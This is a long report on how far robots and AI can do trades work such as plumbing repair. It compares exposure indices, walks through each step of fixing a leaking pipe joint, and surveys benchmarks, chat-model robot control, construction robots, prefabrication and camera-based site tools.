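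The list of abilities also fits the trades badly in places. None of the 52 abilities is a sense of touch, although electricians and plumbers rely on feel to tell whether a thread has caught or a joint has seated. This is probably why touch and force sensing matters least of the 16 capabilities. Removing it moved the average occupation by only 0.4 percentile points in the ranking. Balance, which matters on a ladder, has a relatedness total of 3.98, and stamina has only 2.08. Both lower a tradesperson's score for reasons unrelated to whether a robot can climb a ladder.

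Sartor and colleagues acknowledge that adding up capabilities separately is another weakness. Replacing a socket in an old wall takes sight, reach, touch and judgement together. If a robot got each of these four right nine times out of ten, and its failures were independent, it would finish the job only about 66% of the time.

Sartor and colleagues tested whether the scores depend on the model that gave the ratings. Ratings from a second model, Qwen3-14B, matched only moderately on the individual pairs, with a correlation of 0.81, but the resulting occupation scores correlated at 0.98. Seven people also rated 50 of the pairs. They ranked the pairs in a similar order to the model (a correlation of 0.76), but rated 82% of them as more closely related than the model did. Sartor and colleagues conclude that the scores are good for ranking jobs but shouldn't be read as amounts.

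Another of their checks suggests why the ranking is so stable. They replaced all the relatedness totals with a 1 for each of the 19 physical and movement-related abilities and a 0 for every other ability, and the resulting ranking correlated at 0.93 with the original. Most of the ranking therefore comes from O\*NET's record of which jobs are physical, and the detailed scoring of robot capabilities adds fairly little. This makes the agreement between two language models weaker evidence than it would be if the ranking depended mainly on their scores.

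The capabilities matter somewhat when several change together. Removing any single one moved the average occupation by at most 2.5 percentile points. Removing all four manipulation capabilities moved it by 11.6 points and replaced 36% of the most exposed tenth of occupations, because the ability to handle objects connects robots to most physical jobs.

### Why the two disagree about repair

Across all 774 occupations, the ability scores and the Anthropic scores have a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The correlation rises to 0.87 when Sartor and colleagues average the scores within 22 job families. The ability scores correlate about equally well (0.79) with an older measure that Michael Webb built from the text of robot patents, and all three measures score truck drivers and teachers differently.

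The largest differences are in precise manual work. Dentists, oral surgeons and optometrists score high on abilities, because their work requires dexterity and close vision, and near zero on the Anthropic index, because nobody has shown a robot doing it. Bank teller and casino cashier are among the few jobs that score higher on the Anthropic index than on abilities, presumably because machines that count and dispense money already exist, even though handling cash takes few of the abilities that roboticists care about.

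Repair work resembles dentistry in this respect. Installation, maintenance and repair jobs average +0.92 on the ability score, fifth among the 22 job families, yet general repair is one of Anthropic's examples of work that robots can hardly do at all. Repair uses abilities that robot-builders want to reproduce but haven't yet reproduced well enough.

Neither score predicts when robots will be able to do a repair electrician's work, but the low Anthropic score is the better guide to the next few years because it reflects robots that exist. The ability score is more useful over a forty-year career, but only as a warning that repair isn't protected from robots the way teaching is, since little of teaching requires a body.

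### The order reverses

On the ability score, construction and extraction, which includes mining, is the most exposed family of all. On Felten, Raj and Seamans's score for language models it is the least exposed. Sartor and colleagues compare the two scores for 682 occupations that appear in both, and the averages for some of the families look like this:

| Job family | Robot exposure | Language-model exposure |
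|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | +1.12 | −1.33 |
| Transportation and material moving | +1.01 | −0.73 |
| Production | +0.98 | −0.80 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | +0.92 | −0.84 |
| Healthcare practitioners | +0.06 | +0.12 |
| Office and administrative support | −0.69 | +0.69 |
| Computer and mathematical | −1.11 | +1.45 |
| Legal | −1.43 | +1.39 |

The rank correlation across the 22 families is −0.93, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. Each column has its own scale, so the figures show only how a family ranks within each column. They can't be used to compare how much construction work robots can do with how much legal work language models can do.

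Scores also vary widely around construction's average. At least six of the top twenty occupations are in the construction family, including pile-driver, paving and excavating machine operators. Electricians are in the same family but may have a very different score.

Much of the reversal follows from the method. Both scores use the same O\*NET ability ratings, but one gives most weight to physical abilities and the other to mental ones, so a job that ranks high on one will nearly always rank low on the other. The correlation of −0.93 therefore partly reflects the difference between physical and non-physical jobs.

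The language-model scores have some independent support. Sartor and colleagues combined the pass rates from Mertens and colleagues' tests of written work with the share of tasks that models could speed up at all. By that calculation, models complete about 12% of construction and extraction tasks well enough to use without edits, and 52% of computer and mathematical tasks. The robot scores have no similar test to support them, because nobody in the study judged the work of robots.

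The two groups agree about which workers are most exposed. Anthropic reports that workers with high robot exposure are more likely to be male, less educated and lower paid. In the ability scores, exposure tends to fall as wages rise (rank correlation −0.42) and as required education rises (−0.71). It is highest in jobs with few women. The strongest correlation is with the share of a job's ability weight that goes to originality and flexible thinking (−0.85), so less creative jobs tend to be more exposed. Skilled trades usually need more training than labouring, so electricians probably have lower exposure scores than labourers on the same site, but this is a guess from the averages.

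### The Canadian trades

Statistics Canada's *Potential occupational exposure to artificial intelligence and automation among certified journeypersons* (January 2026) covers 19 trades that have certification in every province and territory. A journeyperson is someone who has finished an apprenticeship or earned a certificate of qualification. The trades include plumbing and carpentry, but also cooking and hairstyling.

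All the trades fall in the half of Canadian occupations with lower AI exposure. Even so, 20.3% of employees in the trades were at high risk of automation, compared with 12.8% in other occupations. High risk means at least a 70% chance that the job becomes automated, about the same threshold that Frey and Osborne used. This is the same reversal as in the American study, found with a method that starts from workers.

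This method has an advantage over the two American indices because its automation risk comes from a survey in which individual people reported how often they did things like physical work, advising or negotiating. Two carpenters can therefore have different risks, whereas O\*NET gives all carpenters one description. The AI half of the study is less independent because it uses a version of the Felten, Raj and Seamans score, which the American comparison is also based on.

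The 7.5-point gap is statistically significant, but the true gap could be quite small or nearly twice as large. The 95% confidence interval is 14.1% to 26.5% for the trades and 11.7% to 13.9% for other occupations, so the two nearly overlap. About four in five trades employees were not at high risk.

A bigger problem is that the survey describes what tradespeople did in 2016. Statistics Canada defines automation as machines doing simple, routine tasks, which fits the programmed robots of that time. The result is probably best read as a sign that some trades jobs are repetitive. It is weak evidence about robots that learn, which might be able to do even less repetitive work. The study also doesn't give separate figures for each trade, so a plumber can't tell how much of the 20.3% comes from cooks or machinists.

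### Rating a job by hand

The four levels in the Anthropic study are simple enough to apply to a particular job, and they are more useful that way than as a national average. The first step is to list the job's tasks and the share of the week each one takes. Each physical task then gets a level, ideally based on evidence of a robot doing that task or something very close to it. Only the tasks a robot could do in that workplace count. These are level 3 tasks on an unstructured site, levels 2 and 3 in a warehouse, and levels 1 to 3 in a factory that its owner would rebuild around robots.

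Here are two invented plumbers. The levels are plausible guesses, and Claude's ratings for the same tasks may differ.

| Task | Likely level | Repair plumber in old houses | Pipe fitter in a prefabrication shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving between jobs | 3 | 15% | 0% |
| Carrying pipe and fittings | 2 | 10% | 20% |
| Cutting and joining new pipe | 1 | 20% | 60% |
| Reaching, removing and replacing old pipe | 0 | 35% | 0% |
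| Finding faults | 0 | 10% | 5% |
| Quotes, records and conversations | Not physical | 10% | 15% |

If desk work counts as 0, the repair plumber scores 0.15 × 3 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.85 out of 3, and the pipe fitter scores 0.20 × 2 + 0.60 × 1 = 1.00. These scores are close, but robots could do 80% of the fitter's work if the owner designed the shop around them, and only 15% of the repair plumber's work in the places where she does it.

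The most sensitive rating is for cutting and joining new pipe. If a robot could do this in an ordinary, fairly tidy building, the rating would rise to level 2, and plumbers fitting out a new hotel with identical bathrooms would be much more exposed. The repair plumber's 15% would stay the same. Fault-finding is harder to rate, because a robot might be able to carry a camera along a pipe but not work out what to do about the leak.

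All of the repair plumber's 15% is driving. A self-driving van could let her spend that time writing quotes, but she would still have to ride in it to the house.

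## Checking the scores against robots at work on real sites

Both robot indices are estimates based on documents. Robots' performance on real jobs is a better test, and repair is a good place to start because the two indices disagree on it.

Suppose a joint in a copper pipe is dripping behind the kitchen units of an occupied house. A plumber has to find the leak, reach it, turn off the water, cut out the old joint, fit a new one, test it and repair whatever she damaged to reach the pipe.

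### A leaking joint, step by step

*Where Autonomy Works*, Epoch AI's review of autonomous robots (Rivière and Denain, 2026), sorts tasks into five categories that suit this comparison. In the "early research stage", developers have shown only fragments of the task. "Significant limits in lab" means that robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints. "Validated in lab" means that most of the skills work in a controlled place with reasonable reliability. "Pilot deployment" is real use of limited scope, and "production deployment" is commercial use of proven value.

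These are rough ratings for the leak, made by applying the scale by hand. They are judgements based on the closest comparable work, and a roboticist might place some of them one category higher or lower.

| Step | What it takes | Rough rating, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Find the leak | Looking into dark, cluttered spaces and working back from a wet patch to its source | Pilot for carrying a camera; significant limits for the rest |
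| Gain access | Emptying a cupboard, removing a panel, perhaps cutting plasterboard without hitting a cable | Early research |
| Isolate the water | Finding the stop valve and turning it, even if it has seized | Significant limits in lab |
| Cut out the joint | Using a tool in a narrow gap, on a pipe that moves and still holds water | Early research |
| Fit the new joint | Lining up, inserting and tightening parts, partly by feel | Significant limits in lab |
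| Test | Restoring the pressure and checking for slow drips | Significant limits in lab |
| Make good | Patching, tiling or painting, then cleaning up | Early research |

Robots are furthest along at the first step, because they can carry cameras into places where people don't fit. *A Hermetic, Transparent Soft Growing Vine Robot System for Pipe Inspection* (2025) describes a soft tube that lengthens as it advances, like a vine. A chemical company wanted to know whether it could repair a failed wastewater pipe without digging a trench. The robot entered through a section of pipe 7.6 cm wide, went round a bend and travelled about 17 metres in all, sending back pictures of the damage. It is useful for drains but far too wide for a kitchen water pipe.

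Inspecting pipes from the outside is harder. In *Coverage First Next Best View for Inspection of Cluttered Pipe Networks* (2026), a robot arm on a wheeled base had to bring a radiation sensor close to a set of pipes. Its depth camera couldn't measure anything nearer than 30 cm and gave false readings when the arm got too close, so the robot sometimes hit the pipes. A better camera would probably fix this, but the space behind a kitchen unit, where plumbers have to reach in, is often shallower than 30 cm.

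The nearest evidence on gaining access is a laboratory experiment in *Maintenance automation* (2025). A robot took apart and reassembled four pieces of equipment without help, including a panel held by screws and one that required it to replace a valve. Replacing a valve counts as plumbing, but in a house the valve may be behind a washing machine and the screws may be painted over, and dealing with those problems takes most of the plumber's time.

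Turning an unfamiliar stop valve resembles turning an unfamiliar key. Rivière and Denain describe a robot from the company Physical Intelligence that unlocked a lockbox and a door, about five times slower than a person. Nobody showed it opening other locks. It turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that the company had trained it on those particular locks.

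Cutting out the joint requires using a tool in a cramped place, and this is where there is the least evidence. The best furniture-assembly robot in the review, from the University of California, Berkeley, held planks in position while a person drove all the screws.

Robots seem better at fitting parts together. In one of the experiments in *LodeStar* (2025), a robot puts a spray nozzle onto a bottle and twists it until it is secure, much as a plumber starts a threaded fitting by hand. Another robot, which Rivière and Denain cite, inserted four types of computer connector without failing, taking 27 seconds for each. The battery maker CATL says that its humanoid robots plug flexible cables into battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed. In all these cases the robot could easily reach the part. Rivière and Denain found no robot that had attempted to connect the cables inside a desktop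 computer's case, where the tight space and poor view are similar to those at the back of a kitchen unit.

Testing mostly uses the same movement as turning a valve, plus patient watching, which cameras are good at. Making good means repairing the surfaces disturbed by the work. Machines already finish large areas of new wall on building sites, but that does not show they can patch a hole around a pipe or match forty-year-old tiles.

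So the walk-through supports the Anthropic index's low rating for general repair. Much of the difficulty is doing the steps in that house, on parts the robot hasn't seen before.

### Why moving around is easier than handling things

Rivière and Denain rated 14 tasks. All three navigation tasks (carrying a person through a building, delivering food and inspecting things under water) have reached pilot or production deployment. The other eleven are industrial and household tasks that involve handling objects, and only warehouse picking has moved beyond the laboratory categories.

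Moving around is easier for robots than handling objects, mainly because it tolerates more error. A robot can be 10 cm off course without consequences when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. A moving robot also seldom has to manage contact forces, and what it learns in simulation transfers more reliably to the real world. Joining pipes leaves especially little room for error, because a fitting a few millimetres out of line will leak.

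Robots can do warehouse picking because the owner can arrange the building around them. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm in a zone without people, moves goods ranging from books to bags of sweets between storage compartments at close to human speed, and calls a person when it can't handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads boxes from shipping containers, apparently faster than people do, but an employee has to bring it to the container. Roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed estimated that such systems are more than 99% reliable, possibly 99.9%.

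Some laundry robots have reached similar figures on uniform items. One from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, with a success rate of 99.4%. Physical Intelligence reports 95% for T-shirts and 75% for harder items such as jeans. Success rates seem to fall quickly as the objects vary more, even when the movement stays much the same.

Roboticists use "transfer" to mean the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks, and Rivière and Denain consider the lack of it the main bottleneck. Most demonstrations show a robot that its developers trained for one task in one setting. The clearest exceptions are Physical Intelligence's robots, which have folded laundry and tidied bedrooms in homes that weren't in their training data. Their training for the tidying used data from about 104 homes. Rivière and Denain advise readers to assume that a skill doesn't transfer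 unless somebody has shown that it does. A repair plumber needs transfer several times a day, whereas a factory can operate without it.

Speed matters less because robots, though typically three to ten times slower than people, can work at night or while the owner is out. It matters more for repairs, where a two-hour job that takes five times as long can leave a family without water for ten hours.

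The review dates from February 2026, and robots have improved since. It also leaves out machines that follow a fixed script or that a person steers remotely, which make up most of the robots in industry.

### Short tasks and long ones

Simulated benchmarks allow a more exact comparison because every team's software faces the same tasks. The best reported success rate on RLBench, a collection of mostly short tasks for a simulated robot arm, is 89.4%. Success rates are far lower on the BEHAVIOR Challenge, which uses whole household chores. Robot Learning Collective, an independent team, won the 2025 edition, completing 12.4% of its attempts in full. NVIDIA's researchers came second with 11.4%, and the fifth-placed team managed 5.2%.

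Much of this gap could come from the length of the chores alone. If a robot succeeded at each short step 89.4% of the time, and any failure ruined the chore, its success rate would fall to 12.4% after about 19 steps. The real chores aren't that simple, since robots can sometimes recover from a mistake and some steps are much harder than others.

The 12.4% leaves out partial progress. Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks teams by a Q-score, which gives partial credit for the share of a chore's goals that the robot reaches. The winner's score was 0.26. Robot Learning Collective reports that its system nearly solved some chores and failed all ten attempts at others, so the average is a poor guide to performance on any particular chore.

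The result is also easy to misread when others report it. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports a finding from Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, that robots fail at about 88% of household tasks. This is almost certainly the same result restated as a failure rate. If so, it measures how well software controlled a simulated robot in a competition, not how physical humanoids performed in homes. The real failure rate in unfamiliar homes may well be no better.

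Stanford made the 2026 challenge harder. It has 100 full-length chores, twice as many as the previous year, and four of its seven simulated settings are new. Teams could train on 20,000 recordings, totaling 1,950 hours, of people steering the robot through chores. Submissions closed in October, and Stanford scheduled the winners' announcement for 4 November. Because the tasks have changed, comparing the winning score with 12.4% wouldn't by itself show how much robots have improved.

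The robotics newsletter itcanthink describes two further problems with leaderboards in *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* Tests on real robots are expensive because somebody has to reset the scene after each attempt, and people start to cheat once a benchmark matters. On RoboArena, where volunteers judge pairs of robot programs against each other, some teams volunteered as judges but often did not finish their assigned evaluations.

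### Chat models in charge of robots

Researchers have worked since at least 2022 on using general language models to control robots, and in 2026 they are testing many newer models, such as Claude. If this works, robots could gain new abilities without specialised training, which would affect how long the gap in repair work lasts.

Anthropic tested the programming side first. In the first phase of *Project Fetch* (Anthropic, 2025), eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, split into two teams, one with access to Claude, and programmed a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. In the second phase (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, *Project Fetch*, 2026), a researcher plugged a laptop into the dog, typed a prompt and approved commands, and the model Claude Opus 4.7 did the rest in three separate trials. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, Opus 4.7 took less than ten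 minutes, compared with 181 for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without it.

Those tasks included connecting to the dog's camera and writing a program to detect the ball. The model still couldn't bring the ball back. It got the dog behind the ball and lined it up, but it controlled the pushes poorly. People steering the dog by hand had brought the ball back after some practice, because they saw it drift and corrected the next push. Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably do it with more time and support, as a more experienced roboticist on their staff did. Using a tool on a stuck pipe also involves a lot of this quick correction.

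*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of models and robots. A model's performance depended heavily on how much of the control it had to provide itself.

At one extreme, the models used pictures of the scene and readings from the gripper to command a simulated robot arm movement by movement in kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. They completed between 0% and 5.5% of these tasks. Newer models reached and grasped objects more often but seldom finished. Much of the difficulty was in locating objects. When the researchers let the models place a cursor on the image and ask what object was there and how far away it was, the success rate of Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the study, rose from 6% to 32% on a set of ten tasks.

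Balancing on legs was harder still. It requires about 83 commands a second, and the models produced one every two and a half to five seconds. Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while the model worked out each command, which is impossible with a real robot. Even with the pauses, no model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor.

At the other extreme, a separate program already trained to move the arm proposed each movement, and the chat model accepted, changed or replaced it. Success rates rose greatly. But on familiar tasks, the arm program did better alone than with any chat model supervising it, because the supervisors overrode good proposals. The supervisors helped on three new tasks that the arm program couldn't do at all, where Mythos Preview solved a significant share. A supervisor like this might be most valuable in a home kitchen, where the robot often encounters things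 its program wasn't trained to handle.

The trials with a real robot dog were less encouraging. Opus 4.6 detected a small bin ahead but misclassified it as out of the way, walked the dog into it and dragged it along for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast steered the dog towards its target's reflection in a glass door until the researchers stopped it. No model completed one loop of the office corridors using the camera alone, and houses also have many corridors and reflections.

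These tests used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier. In *Robot-Use Agents* (September 2026), Phillip Isola of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argues that the old objections to using chat models as robot controllers are weakening with newer models such as Fable and Astra. He thinks the important change is how fast abilities could spread. Engineers now fit a custom program to each type of robot. If a chat model in a data centre could steer any robot with an internet connection, existing robots could gain abilities overnight. Isola also says that robots controlled this way are still far less capable than those with dedicated software, and that delays and unreliability remain a problem, especially where safety is at stake.

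For the trades, the more immediate effect is probably on setup. A contractor who now needs a robotics engineer to adapt a drilling machine to a new building may soon be able to do it in an hour with a chat model. This would make existing machines useful on smaller jobs, though it wouldn't improve their dexterity.

### Machines at work on building sites

Athow and Hale (2026), in *Construction sites are probably one of the hardest environments*, report the view that building sites are among the worst places for an autonomous machine. Machines do work on them, but nearly all do one repetitive step in an open, flat or uniform part of the site.

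Before crews build the inside of a large building, somebody has to measure and mark on the floor where the walls, pipes and ducts will go. This job is called layout, and Dusty Robotics makes a small robot that prints the lines. Normally each trade comes in, marks out its own work, leaves and returns later. According to Autodesk's *Digital Builder Ep 138*, one contractor had the marks for every trade printed before the crews arrived, so the trades could walk the floor together and see where a pipe and a duct would collide. The robot needs an open floor and a coordinated set of digital drawings, which old houses seldom have. It saves electricians and plumbers an occasional hour of marking, but they still do the installation.

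Robots and workers also split the work of installing ceiling fixtures and reinforcing bridge decks. The toolmaker Hilti sells a robot, the Jaibot, that drills anchor holes overhead from a digital plan, and workers then hang the pipes and cable trays. On bridge decks, a crew lays out the steel bars, and then the TyBot moves along a frame above them and ties them where they cross.

Drywall-finishing robots coat and smooth the joints between plasterboard sheets. Canvas, which makes such robots, told Fortune (2024) that they take about two days to do work that takes a crew five, partly because their accuracy removes some of the usual steps. People oversee the robots, adjust the schedule and handle safety. The comparison comes from the company and counts days on one stage of the work, so it doesn't show that the crew's total hours fell by 60%. The robots also work in favourable conditions, on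 large new walls in unoccupied buildings.

Bricklaying shows that a well-publicised machine can take a long time to change a trade. Fortune (2019) reported that Construction Robotics had used its machines, including SAM (short for semi-automated mason), on 165 sites in three countries over three years. The training director of the masons' union said members felt that SAM was replacing them and that "in a way, it could", and the union began training them to use it. Hadrian X, another bricklaying machine, could build the walls of a house in a day, using blocks twelve times the size of ordinary bricks. Builders have to switch to these blocks to use it, so its hourly block count is a poor guide to how it would perform with ordinary bricks.

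The largest recent step is in earthmoving. Bedrock Robotics, founded by former engineers of the robotaxi firm Waymo, fits sensors and a computer to a contractor's own excavators in less than a day. It tested the system for about a year with people supervising. Construction Digital's *Bedrock Robotics* reports that by November 2025, supervised machines were digging across a 130-acre factory site. In August 2026 the company took the operators out of the cabs.

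Construction Dive's *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites* (2026) reports that a site manager sets the plan for the excavators. They work alongside other equipment, but only in conditions that Bedrock has approved, and they stop if a person or object comes too close or the system detects a fault. The sites include a water treatment plant in Nevada and a project that involves moving 1.2 million cubic yards of earth (about 920,000 cubic metres), though the autonomous machines could be moving much less than that.

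Excavators suit automation partly because they make up about a quarter of a typical contractor's fleet and, according to Bedrock, take an operator around five years to master. Digging also allows for errors that would ruin a pipe joint. This is good evidence for one part of the ability score, its high ranking of machine operators.

Solar farms also suit robots because they have long rows of identical posts and panels. Some manufacturers sell machines that drive the steel posts, a job much like that of the pile-driver operators at the top of the ability ranking. *MasTec partners to deploy physical AI on renewables projects* (Thibault, November 2026) reports that the contractor MasTec will use robotics from the start-up Gritt across its solar sites. This is only a plan, so it is better evidence of demand than of performance.

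Industry figures show robot use growing, but they are hard to interpret. *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* (Construction Dive, 2026) reports that robot use among contractors surveyed by the research firm BuiltWorlds grew 45% in a year, and that the group running only pilots nearly tripled. The trade magazine Contractor (2026) reports that BuiltWorlds found adoption had more than doubled. The two figures probably count different kinds of use. Neither shows how much of the work robots do, since a contractor who tries one layout printer on one floor could count as a user.

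An executive at Big-D Construction told Robotics and Automation News (2026) that all of the company's projects will have some tools from FieldAI, which makes control software for robots. But Daniel Ahmoye of the consulting firm McKinsey told Construction Dive that construction robotics is at an early stage. He has seen the most promising results from small robots that do repetitive work such as drilling and painting in controlled parts of a site.

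### Taking the work to a factory

A builder who can't bring a capable robot to the site can move the work to the robot by prefabricating parts of the building. In a hotel with two hundred identical bathrooms, a plumber working on site would stand in a half-built room to cut and join the pipes behind each one. In a workshop, a machine cuts every length to size, a jig holds the pieces in the same position each time, and a robot arm can make the joints. Lorries then bring finished pipe assemblies or whole bathrooms to the site, and the plumber connects them to the building's supply and drains.

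None of this needs a robot with general skills. Rivière and Denain give the example of an industrial arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. Such arms have worked well for decades, but they fall outside the review because they follow a script. A task could therefore still be automated, despite robots' low scores for handling objects on unfamiliar sites, if somebody can redesign it as a factory task.

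Fortune's 2019 article describes Toggle, a New York company that uses industrial robots to make the rebar cages that reinforce concrete. Toggle brings the bars to the robots in its workshop, whereas a robot on a bridge deck has to find where the bars cross.

The trade organisation Explore The Trades accepts in *Automation Doesn’t Threaten The Trades* that machines may learn to prefabricate much plumbing and piping. Whether this threatens a particular plumber depends on how much of her work is new installation that is repetitive and small enough to transport. Prefabrication works best in hotels, hospitals, data centres and blocks of flats, while a one-off house may not justify the design work. In the house with the leaking joint, the pipe is already in the wall, so even with a perfect factory-made replacement, the plumber would still have to get at the old joint, remove it and connect the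 new one.

The work that stays on site also changes. Joining finished sections may take fewer and less skilled people than building from loose pipe, or it may take more skilled ones, because a section that is slightly out of line leaves no room for adjustment. This change may matter more to apprentices than the arrival of robots, since many of them learn by cutting and joining simple runs of new pipe.

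### How soon the gap might close

Forecasts that robots will soon handle jobs like the leaking joint are based on how fast robots have improved recently. In *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist who created the Robot Olympics, a list of hard household challenges, told Scientific American that he had wildly underestimated what robots with cameras and simple grippers could do. He had expected that a robot would need a sense of force to turn a key or spread peanut butter. Physical Intelligence's robot did both using only vision, after people had steered it through each task many times and the company's engineers had trained a model on the recordings. Video of tradespeople at work might one day provide more training examples.

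There is also some evidence that broad training produces skills that transfer. The Toyota Research Institute compared a model with broad prior training against models trained for single tasks, over 1,800 runs on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. The broadly trained model matched or beat the single-task models on nearly every task. When Physical Intelligence trained a robot in about 104 homes, it did almost as well in new homes as a robot trained in those new homes. If the same held for plumbing, a company could collect data from a few hundred houses and sell a robot that worked in thousands of others.

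People who expect automation to take a long time point to reliability. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded in about 52% of attempts at the Olympic tasks. At that rate for each of the seven steps of the pipe repair, a robot would complete about one job in a hundred. To fail at only one job in a hundred, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.86% of the time. This calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that the steps are independent and that the robot never recovers from a mistake. But mistakes are unusually expensive in this work, because a badly tightened joint may hold during the test and flood the kitchen a week later.

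Self-driving cars are the closest precedent for the last stretch. Waymo now carries passengers in eleven US cities, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that its cars crash less often than human drivers. But Construction Dive notes that dozens of them got stuck in San Francisco on 4 July 2026 and helped cause a huge traffic jam. Waymo got this far with one kind of machine doing one kind of task on roads built to common rules, whereas the space behind kitchen units isn't laid out to any.

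Companies can close part of the gap by having people take over remotely. Loki Robotics ran cleaning robots in offices and on campuses for more than six months in eight-hour shifts, and staff steered them remotely through many unusual cases. A plumber might one day guide several repair robots from an office. That would automate some of the work long before robots could do all of it, but the robots would still need hands that could do the repairs.

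Forecasts that robots won't be able to do a job have a mixed record too. In the 1980s a friend advised Roger Wakefield to become a plumber because robots would never be able to do the work. He has been a master plumber for more than 40 years, and the friend has been right so far, according to WHYY's *Why trade jobs like plumbing are safe from A.I*. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because for most of those years robots couldn't learn from demonstrations.

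The disagreement is mainly about whether skills learned from many examples will transfer to places that are cramped, wet and different each time. Tidying bedrooms is encouraging evidence, but a robot can easily fix a mistake like dropping a toy, and bedrooms vary less than the insides of walls. On present evidence, robots seem likely to take on more of the repetitive work in large new buildings within a few years. Robots that can repair pipes in occupied houses without human help seem much further off, and any date would be a guess.

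A few results, if published, would justify moving that guess to an earlier date. The strongest evidence would be a robot replacing fittings in houses that were not in its training data, with a report of how many attempts it made, including failures, and how often a person stepped in.

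## Specifying an AI tool that improves site work from images and video

A tool that only analyzes images or video of the work avoids the dexterity problems that hold robots back, because the worker still does everything by hand. It needs a camera and software that can interpret the footage, and it must give someone useful information. Contractors can already buy such tools, but sellers describe three different tasks in much the same words.

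Site tracking compares pictures of a whole building with the plan to find work that is late, missing or in the wrong place. Task guidance follows one worker through a procedure and must warn of a mistake while there is still time to fix it. Fault diagnosis starts from a photo or short video of something broken and suggests causes and the next test to run.

| | Site tracking | Task guidance | Fault diagnosis |
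|---|---|---|---|
| Usual camera | 360-degree camera on a helmet or pole | Smart glasses or a chest camera | Phone |
| What the software compares the picture with | Building model and schedule | Ordered list of steps | Manual, fault history, the worker's description |
| Acceptable delay | Up to a day or so | Seconds | A minute or two |
| Costly failure | Reporting work as finished when it isn't | Missing a dangerous mistake, or raising so many false alarms that the worker ignores them | Sending the worker to the wrong part, or to a live one |

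A buyer can rule out many products by writing down who will act on the output and how soon. For example, a site manager can use a report on Monday about Friday's work, but that report would come too late for an electrician who is about to close a panel.

### Capturing the work

Pipes and cables in a new wall may be visible for only a few days before another crew covers them with plasterboard. A tracking tool that records each floor once a month will never capture some of them, no matter how good its software is. The specification should therefore include a capture schedule as well as the choice of camera.

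In *Agent2BIM*, Wang and García de Soto (2026) recorded two places in several ways and had an AI agent build a 3D model from each recording. The places were a laboratory with 103 objects to find and a garage ceiling with 107 pipes, sprinklers, cable trays and fittings. Some phones have LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and surveyors use a more accurate version on a tripod.

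| Recording | Laboratory objects found (of 103) | Placed within 20 cm (of 102) | Ceiling parts found (of 107) | Typical position error on the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360-degree photos | 100 | 9 | 12 | 113 cm |
| Phone video | 98 | 39 | 46 | 46 cm |
| Phone LiDAR scan with photos | 103 | 88 | 91 | 5 cm |
| Tripod laser scan | 87 | 76 | 80 | 1 cm |
| Tripod laser scan with 360-degree photos | 102 | 82 | 99 | Not comparable |

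The last row flatters that combination, because Wang and García de Soto made their reference models by refining its output.

In the laboratory, ordinary photos were enough to identify objects but not to locate them precisely. They could be used to check whether the sockets had been fitted, but not whether a pipe was clear of a duct. On the ceiling, the photos weren't enough to find most of the parts, partly because the bare surfaces had few features for the software to match between pictures. The tripod scanner measured precisely but missed dark screens and found only two of six wall sockets.

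For a small firm, a phone with LiDAR looks like the best value, but its pipe diameters were typically off by 23%, so a 22 mm pipe might come out as 17 or 27 mm. That makes the scan too inaccurate for ordering fittings. The phone also found only four of the eight cable-tray sections. The test covered only two rooms, but the difference between photos and depth data is too large for the choice of rooms to explain.

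Recording technique also matters. The pilot tests in *Semantic BIM enrichment for firefighting assets* (2025) led to simple rules for 360-degree video: walking at a steady pace, keeping the pole upright, recording at the highest resolution and opening doors beforehand. Someone has to be paid to do this for every recording.

Task guidance usually relies on first-person video from a camera on the worker, whose hands cover the joint while making it. The tool can ask the worker to hold still and show the finished joint, but three seconds on each of 500 steps a day adds up to 25 minutes, so it's worth asking only where a mistake would be expensive.

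Smart glasses have their own limits. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026), a review, lists obstruction, changing light, noise, unstable networks and short battery life among the conditions that industrial glasses must handle. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026) adds gloves, dust, oil and protective equipment. The prototype in *Pro²Assist* (2026) gives step-by-step help through glasses whose battery lasts up to five hours, and it sends video over Wi-Fi to a separate computer for processing. That setup would suit a workshop, but a plumber in a basement with no signal would need a tool that runs on her phone, or at least one that clearly shows when it has stopped analysing the video.

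A photo of a terminal doesn't show whether it is live or how tight the screw is, and a photo of a pipe doesn't show the pressure inside. A tool that needs these facts should ask for a reading from a voltage tester, torque wrench or pressure gauge. Even a photo of the meter may not show which terminals the probes were touching. The software must never tell a worker that a circuit is dead based on how it looks.

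### Locating the shot

A picture of an unfinished wall is useless for tracking unless the software can work out which wall it is. Satellite positioning is poor indoors, so most tools estimate the camera's path from the pictures. Bikandi, Shaheer and colleagues (2025), in *BIM-Constrained Optimization for Accurate Localization and Deviation Correction in Construction Monitoring*, explain that this is hard on building sites because bare surfaces have few features to follow, the site keeps changing, and small errors accumulate. The estimated position drifts, so a drawing laid over the live view slides out of line with the building.

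One remedy is to match the walls in the pictures to the walls in the building information model (BIM), the 3D digital plan that many large projects use. *BIM-Informed Visual SLAM for Construction Environments* (2025) reports that, on real sites, this reduced the error in the estimated camera path by an average of about 25% compared with the best existing methods.

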